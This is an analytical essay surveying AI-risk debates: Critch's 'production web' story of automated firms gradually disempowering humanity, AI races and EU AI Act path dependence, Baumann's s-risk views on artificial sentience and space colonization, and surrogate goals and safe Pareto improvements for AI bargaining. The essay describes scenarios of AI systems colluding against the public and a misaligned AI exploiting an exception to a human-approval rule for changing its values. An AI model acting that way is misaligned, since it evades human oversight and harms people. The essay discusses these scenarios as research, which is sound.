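Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI but no single person or machine is responsible. In the best-known story, automated companies form a "production web" and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

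Other alignment researchers objected that the AIs in this story are simply misaligned. If a company's AI chief executive really served its shareholders, it would not keep producing while they suffocated. It would explain the danger to the board and look for a deal with the other companies, whose AIs would have the same reason to make one. People could also ask their aligned AIs to design better ways of cooperating. The researchers also doubted that caring for humans would make a company much less competitive. Some thought that coordination between reasonably aligned AIs would be much like coordination between people, so improving today's institutions would do more good than research on groups of AIs.

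Critch replied that the board may already have stopped holding the conversations in which the AI would give that warning. Regular meetings slow a company down, so the board tells its AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway because rivals are doing the same. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law can obstruct. He accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought the advantage of ignoring them could still be large early on, when companies are competing for position.

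He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives less than 10⁻⁴³. This is a good warning against treating a nearly aligned system as fully aligned, though it does not show that small errors in real AIs would multiply in this way. People can often notice an error and correct it before the next one.

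The disagreement is partly about where one more researcher would do the most good. Critch favored work on bargaining and joint governance because large technology companies were already trying hard to make their systems do what they wanted. He said he would change his mind if the companies stopped. His critics' point about aligned advisers is somewhat persuasive for the case in the table above, where both companies would gain from a deal. It is less persuasive when the victims are outsiders, because an AI that serves its owner faithfully has no reason to bargain for them.

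Critch and Krueger give historical examples for both sides. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy. But competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Critch had worked as an algorithmic stock trader. The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners intended, but markets recovered quickly, so it is weak evidence about whether such a failure could be permanent. Critch and Krueger don't try to settle which side is right. They recommend working on multi/multi problems before the world needs the solutions.

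Other researchers have since taken up both halves of Critch's worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, extends the argument about a machine economy to culture and government. If culture and government depend less on human labour and participation, people could lose influence over them without any sudden takeover. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), divide failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In collusion, the two companies agree at the public's expense. Both papers develop the theory, but neither establishes that such failures would end in extinction.

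Perry returned to the subject in 2021 with two computer scientists. According to *Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast*, he discussed "multi-multi alignment" with Roman Yampolskiy in March, and in May he talked with Bart Selman about the parts of alignment that industry incentives won't solve.

### Races and how to leave them

Perry had already discussed competition with two policy specialists in the Future of Life Institute's *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020). Nicolas Moës, an economist, represented the think tank The Future Society in Brussels. Jared Brown advised FLI on its dealings with the US government. Brown said that if two countries or companies see a great advantage in being first, each is more likely to cut corners on safety.

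Moës thought this applied to some kinds of AI work more than others. A method that makes AI safer is useful to everyone, so countries can share it without losing anything. More powerful AI gives its owner an advantage, and he agreed that people would race for that. He also worried about a slower danger, that the United States and China might come to use separate technologies. They would then need each other less and have less to lose from an open conflict.

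When Perry suggested that racing was simply rational, both guests disagreed. Brown said it depends on how much risk the competitors see, and that they may stop racing once they understand that both could lose. Moës said someone can build an institution that both sides accept as legitimate and that holds them to their promises. In the example of the two companies, this would be whoever collects the 3-million-dollar fine. Setting it up takes money and effort, but Moës thought the result would be worth it. Both men worked for organizations that were trying to do this, so they had a professional interest in the argument.

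Brown said legal liability was one of the main issues governments had to decide, and warned them against exempting AI from it just to encourage its use. Liability is a standard remedy for externalities because it makes whoever causes harm pay for it. It works less well for the harms Critch had in mind, because a court may be unable to decide which of a thousand interacting systems was at fault, and no one can collect damages after an extinction.

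In April 2021 Perry discussed similar problems with Jaan Tallinn, who saw the adoption of AI as a process of delegation. They also discussed the difficulties this creates for international coordination. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Tallinn said that people join races because others have joined, and then cannot get out. This was one reason, he said, why people who are afraid of AI cannot just turn it off. A company or an army whose rivals have handed decisions to faster machines would fall behind if it took its own decisions back.

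Tallinn also mentioned the repair of the ozone layer as a success for the United Nations. But he noted that most of the world's institutions for coordination are older than the internet, and he hoped that new technology could improve on them. His example was the blockchain, which lets people all over the world agree on a piece of data without having to trust anyone to maintain it. A blockchain could help rivals record a promise, but it would not show whether a laboratory had secretly broken it, and detecting that is the harder part of most agreements about AI.

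### How long early policy lasts

Moës and Brown mainly argued that AI policy is path dependent, meaning that early decisions limit later ones. Moës expected the first AI law to "shape the box" in which later laws would develop. Brown said that governments typically return to a subject only once in five or even ten years, so a brilliant idea that arrives three years late may have missed its chance. Legislators also like to copy earlier laws, so if an early law includes requirements for safety and robustness, later legislators may reuse them even if the people who first proposed them no longer have any influence.

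This led to the advice that people worried about artificial general intelligence should help write "evergreen" laws, which can adapt as AI becomes more powerful, and should start by working on ordinary problems such as fairness and privacy. Moës said it was still too early to bring up general intelligence in Brussels policy meetings. Someone who talked about nothing else would seem irrelevant and would later have to compete for attention with advisers who had 10 or 20 years of experience.

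Moës told Perry that the European Union intended to have AI legislation within five years. The European Commission published its white paper on AI the day after the episode came out and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, within that period. The final law kept the white paper's basic approach of stricter rules for riskier uses, as path dependence would suggest.

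The Commission's 2021 draft did not include the rules most relevant to Moës and Brown's long-term concerns, which are the separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added these during the negotiations, with extra duties for the developers of models that pose "systemic risk". Late ideas could therefore still get into the law, although they had to fit a framework designed for something else. Less than five years after the negotiations, in November 2025, the Commission reopened the text by proposing to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

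Moës also expected European rules to spread through the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow EU law to keep their access to the European market and foreign legislators borrow from it. His example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Brown added a "Sacramento effect", because California had adopted much of that law in its Consumer Privacy Act and has an economy the size of a large country's. He wasn't sure that either place would keep its lead, since other governments might dislike the results and try to move first.

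AI laws in the United States also suggest that an early lead can be fragile. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems that resembled the European approach in several ways. The state postponed the law in August 2025, before it took effect.

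## 2023: Tobias Baumann on space colonization, artificial sentience and cooperative AI

Critch, Moës and Brown focused mainly on keeping AI safe and under control. In March 2023, Gus Docker hosted two episodes with Tobias Baumann that returned to Sotala's question of how much suffering a future civilization might contain. Baumann had recently published a short book on s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). He wrote it mainly for effective altruists who already prioritized the long-term future, as he explained in *New book on s-risks*.

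### Minds that are cheap to make

In the first episode, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Baumann was wary of giving examples of s-risks. He said that any single example sounds far-fetched, and that most s-risks are probably ones nobody has thought of. He gave a few anyway, including a permanent world dictatorship. He chose to discuss the technology of artificial sentience, meaning computer programs that can feel.

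If a program could suffer, copying it would make it easy to create a huge number of suffering minds. They would probably have no power or political representation, and people might not care what happened to them. Baumann compared this to factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat. A sentient AI assistant could be just as convenient, and its users might prefer not to think about how it felt. Like Sotala and Gloor, he worried about a sadistic minority.

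Baumann thought artificial sentience was probably possible in principle, but he said we can infer little from that about whether anyone will create it. For example, people could build cities under the sea but haven't. He also pointed out that animals are our only clear example of sentience. Evolution gave them pain and pleasure, which help them learn, while a language model learns by predicting the next word. That difference makes the comparison with animals weak, but it doesn't prove that a language model feels nothing.

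He didn't trust people's intuitions on this either, because they are likely to sympathize with a program that sounds human or runs inside a cute robot. Docker worried that people would waste resources caring for machines that feel nothing. Baumann was more worried that after enough false alarms, AI researchers might dismiss anyone who raised the subject, even when a system really was sentient.

When Docker asked for his own view, Baumann said the language models of 2023 were probably not sentient. He also thought AI sentience was rather unlikely in the next 20 or 30 years, as long as AI did not advance too rapidly. AI has advanced very rapidly since then, which makes his forecast less reassuring.

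At least one leading developer has now acted on this possibility. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown what the company described as apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. This is weak evidence of suffering, because a model trained on human writing could produce distressed text without feeling anything. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status. But the measure was easy to adopt, and it fits Baumann's advice to take precautions while the question is unresolved.

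### Whether anyone can help

Docker then asked how anyone could know what would reduce suffering in the distant future. Baumann agreed that the future is hard to predict and that later people may undo whatever we do now, but he thought something would probably help. He argued that if the future contains a million or a billion times as many beings as the present, even a small influence on it could be worth more than a large influence today. According to Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann similarly argues in the book that far more individuals will live in the long-term future than in the present and near future.

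Large numbers strengthen this argument only if we have some idea which actions do good. Suppose a campaign will affect a trillion future beings, with a 51% chance of helping them and a 49% chance of harming them by the same amount. The expected result equals helping 2% of them, or 20 billion. If the chances are 50% each, the expected result is zero, however many beings there are.

Baumann answered that the chances are not always even. Enlightenment philosophers who argued for democracy and the rule of law had good reason to expect their ideas to do good, and he thought they were right. The example is fair, but we remember those philosophers partly because they succeeded. Docker asked what someone in the 13th century might have done to prevent future suffering, and suggested that someone too certain could have done a lot of harm.

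Docker also asked whether this reasoning leads to fanaticism about tiny probabilities, a problem Baumann recognized as Pascal's mugging. Baumann said he specialized in s-risks partly because so few others did, and he praised people who work on farmed and wild animals today. He recommended taking speculative ideas seriously, "but also not too seriously". This advice is sensible, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem. Baumann used expected value to argue for working on the far future, but he declined to accept all of its conclusions and didn't say where he would stop.

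Attempts to help can also backfire. Docker gave the example of research that is meant to prevent artificial sentience but ends up showing people how to create it. Baumann agreed that researchers should avoid such work, at least until people are ready to treat artificial minds well. He worried most about a backlash. Some of these ideas sound crazy if people explain them carelessly, and he did not want them to become part of the culture war.

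Baumann concluded that the most important task for now is to put future people in a better position to reduce s-risks, which he called capacity building. It includes finding more people who care about the problem and learning more about it.

Docker objected that people have made most progress in fields where they quickly find out whether they were right, whereas nobody will know for centuries whether work on s-risks succeeded. He suggested working on present problems and learning from those. Baumann agreed that the lack of feedback was a major problem, but doubted that present problems would provide the right kind. Someone who campaigns for an animal welfare law finds out whether it passes, but learns little from that about how to reduce suffering in the distant future.

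He was right about that, but capacity building has the same weakness. An organization can count its researchers and publications without learning whether any of them will reduce suffering. Capacity building does keep more options open than a large intervention now would, so a mistake should be easier to correct.

### A million or a billion times larger

The second Future of Life Institute episode began with space colonization. Baumann said that if humanity spread between stars and galaxies, its population could grow by a factor of a million or a billion. Existing kinds of suffering, multiplied by such numbers, would be enough to make this an s-risk.

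As a rough calculation, suppose that animals have existed for about 600 million years, that each of those years contained as much suffering as a year does now, and that expansion multiplied the current yearly amount, including the suffering of wild animals, by a million. The larger civilization would then contain as much suffering in about 600 years as the whole history of animal life. If the factor were a billion, it would take about seven months.

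Baumann was nevertheless fairly skeptical that large-scale settlement would happen. Mars is a wasteland, he said, and people are far from running out of room on Earth. Docker suggested that a settlement elsewhere could protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano. Baumann replied that a bunker in Antarctica might do, since even after a nuclear war Earth would probably be less hostile than Mars. He thought this was at most a reason to have an outpost somewhere, and that a few outposts or asteroid mines would not raise the stakes much.

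He had made the case in more detail in a May 2020 essay, *Thoughts on space colonisation*. Europeans settled the Americas because the land was about as hospitable as their own and they hoped to get rich. Antarctica is about as easy to reach, but it has only research stations because living there is unpleasant. Baumann thought space was more like Antarctica. Even around London, he noted, there is unused land within 30 miles of the centre. People lack space close to jobs, resources and other people, and a distant colony can't provide that.

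The essay also gives reasons why this might change. Future AI systems might want the matter and energy in space. Economic competition might push everyone to create as many descendants or digital workers as possible, or people might come to believe they should create as many happy beings as they can. Baumann added that what matters is the technical capacity to create suffering, which doesn't require people to live in space. Someone could use resources in space to run sentient programs, or send simple life to other planets, so his doubts about human settlement are only partly reassuring.

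### Expansion as protection

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about the future of humanity, makes the opposite case in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He was replying to a 2018 article by the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres. Torres had argued that colonists would evolve into many species with different cultures and beliefs, and would live in constant fear of one another or at war.

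Ćirković thinks this projects human aggression too far into the future. He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, and that beings that no longer reproduce biologically would probably stop being aggressive. He also argues that interstellar war would make little sense, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances to fight a well-supplied defender when there would be billions of undefended stars to use instead. His point about distance is stronger, because digital beings would still compete if some copied themselves more than others, which is another kind of selection.

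His positive argument is that a species on one planet is fragile. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in 100 million per year. Over a billion years, that makes extinction almost certain unless people can deflect asteroids or live elsewhere. He also argues that if humanity stays on Earth, another intelligent species could fill the galaxy, and nobody can be sure it would cause less suffering than we would.

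Caleb Peppiatt (2026), in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues for waiting. He wrote the book during an internship at Baumann's own Center for Reducing Suffering. In his view, people should not do something now if all of these are true:

- they could not reverse it,
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe,
- nobody can yet reliably prevent that catastrophe, and
- they could do it later without losing comparable benefits.

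He thinks sending microbes to other star systems and founding independent colonies that can expand further both meet this test. Peppiatt is more open to settlement within the solar system, which he thinks people may be able to govern more reliably.

The asteroid figure supports some delay. At one in 100 million per year, waiting a thousand years adds a risk of about one in 100,000. Human-made dangers are a better reason to hurry, because engineered diseases or a war could kill everyone much sooner. But a colony meant to survive the loss of Earth has to be self-sufficient, and a self-sufficient colony might later expand without anyone's permission. This makes it hard to get the protection Ćirković wants while keeping the control Peppiatt wants. Waiting also requires agreement from every country and company able to leave Earth.

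### Moral circle expansion

Later in the second episode, Docker and Baumann discussed moral circle expansion, or extending moral concern to more beings, such as animals and possibly sentient AI. In the first episode, Baumann had said that spreading better values reduces s-risks, and that moral progress should ideally come before anyone creates artificial minds. One reason is that once an industry depends on such minds, its owners and customers will have something to lose from protecting them, a problem that campaigners against factory farming already face.

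Wider concern would help most with suffering that comes from indifference. It might do less if people cared about artificial minds in general but were wrong about which ones could feel. Its effect on space settlement is also uncertain, because someone who values happy digital minds may want to create as many as possible. An agent that cares about more beings may also give an enemy more to threaten, as in Sotala and Gloor's extortion scenario. Docker and Baumann next discussed cooperative AI, and research in that field includes one proposal for dealing with such threats.

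### Surrogate goals

Baumann had set out the proposal in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), after the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld raised the idea with him. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that threats will target that goal instead of something that matters.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. The other figures here are invented. Alice demands $200, the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales, and Bob's AI agent gives in to such threats 80% of the time. A surrogate goal would work like this:

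1. Bob makes his agent care about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money, exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements.
2. He proves to Alice that the agent now has this goal.
3. Alice threatens to burn $100 instead of buying advertisements. The agent still pays her 80% of the time.
4. When it refuses, she burns the money and Bob's business is unharmed.

| Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
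|---|---|---|
| Buy advertisements | 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $360 | 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $100 = $140 |
| Burn money | 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $0 = $160 | 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $100 = $140 |

Bob saves $200 on average and Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to resist the change. In an s-risk scenario, the original threat might be to create millions of suffering minds. Carrying out a threat against a surrogate goal would waste resources but hurt nobody.

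Alice has no reason to prefer burning money either, since both threats earn her $140. Bob could make his agent slightly more stubborn about advertisements, so that it gives in 79% of the time. The advertisement threat would then earn her only $137. But if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal, Bob would have changed how his agent responds to real threats without gaining anything.

The idea can fail in several ways. If Alice doesn't believe the agent cares about burned money, she will go back to advertisements. She might also make both threats at once. The surrogate goal could distract the agent from its ordinary work, so Baumann's own example was something that almost never occurs, a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. But the price of platinum could change. If the sphere became much cheaper to make, extortion would become more attractive, and if it became too expensive, threats would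 return to the original target.

Bob also has to guess how much Alice would lose from each threat, including the damage to her reputation, and she may be the only one who knows. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) treats this as a common challenge to the idea. Another problem arises when there are many agents. If each member of a family chose a different surrogate goal, a criminal might go back to threatening someone's life, because that would frighten all of them at once.

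Even when everything works, Bob loses $160 on average. Surrogate goals limit the damage from threats that people carry out, but they don't make extortion unprofitable.

Yudkowsky had objected that an AI would want to remove such a meaningless goal. Baumann replied that the AI could also value keeping its new goals, though he admitted that it's unclear how to build in that commitment.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Just telling the model about the goal worked poorly. Training the model further on examples worked much better, and so did a method that used three separate prompts. In that method, the model first decided whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote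 it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the further-trained models. The results are encouraging, but the experiment used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only let them give in or refuse. It also didn't test whether a real opponent would believe the goal was real and change its threats.

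### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) studied mathematically in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Two rivals can therefore accept such a change without agreeing on who would have won without it.

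Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
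| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the new one. This keeps the payoffs in the same order and halves the gaps between them, so a player who would have dared in the first game should also dare in the second. But nobody does worse in any row, and the crash is much less harmful.

The players create the new game by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper and promising to act on the result in an agreed way. If both write "dare", they choose at random between really crashing and both swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of the crash. Each player's expected payoff is then 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. The better payoffs in the other rows come from a third move, "concede", which only the second player has. It gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would not normally choose it. If the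 first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, leaving them with 5 and 3.

The crash has to remain possible, because otherwise both players could write "dare" at no risk. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on randomly generated games. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger than earlier methods had.

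All of this depends on promises that the other side can trust. Even then, agents may disagree about which improvement to adopt, or may make greater demands because conflict has become less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a partial answer called renegotiation. Each agent bargains as it normally would, but if the result is a conflict, both switch to an outcome better for everyone.

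*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* assumes that advanced AIs will probably use such methods without any special help, but it describes a risk that someone will accidentally rule them out first. For example, a developer might adopt a reasonable safety rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suggests an exception for that case, but a misaligned AI could exploit it. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.
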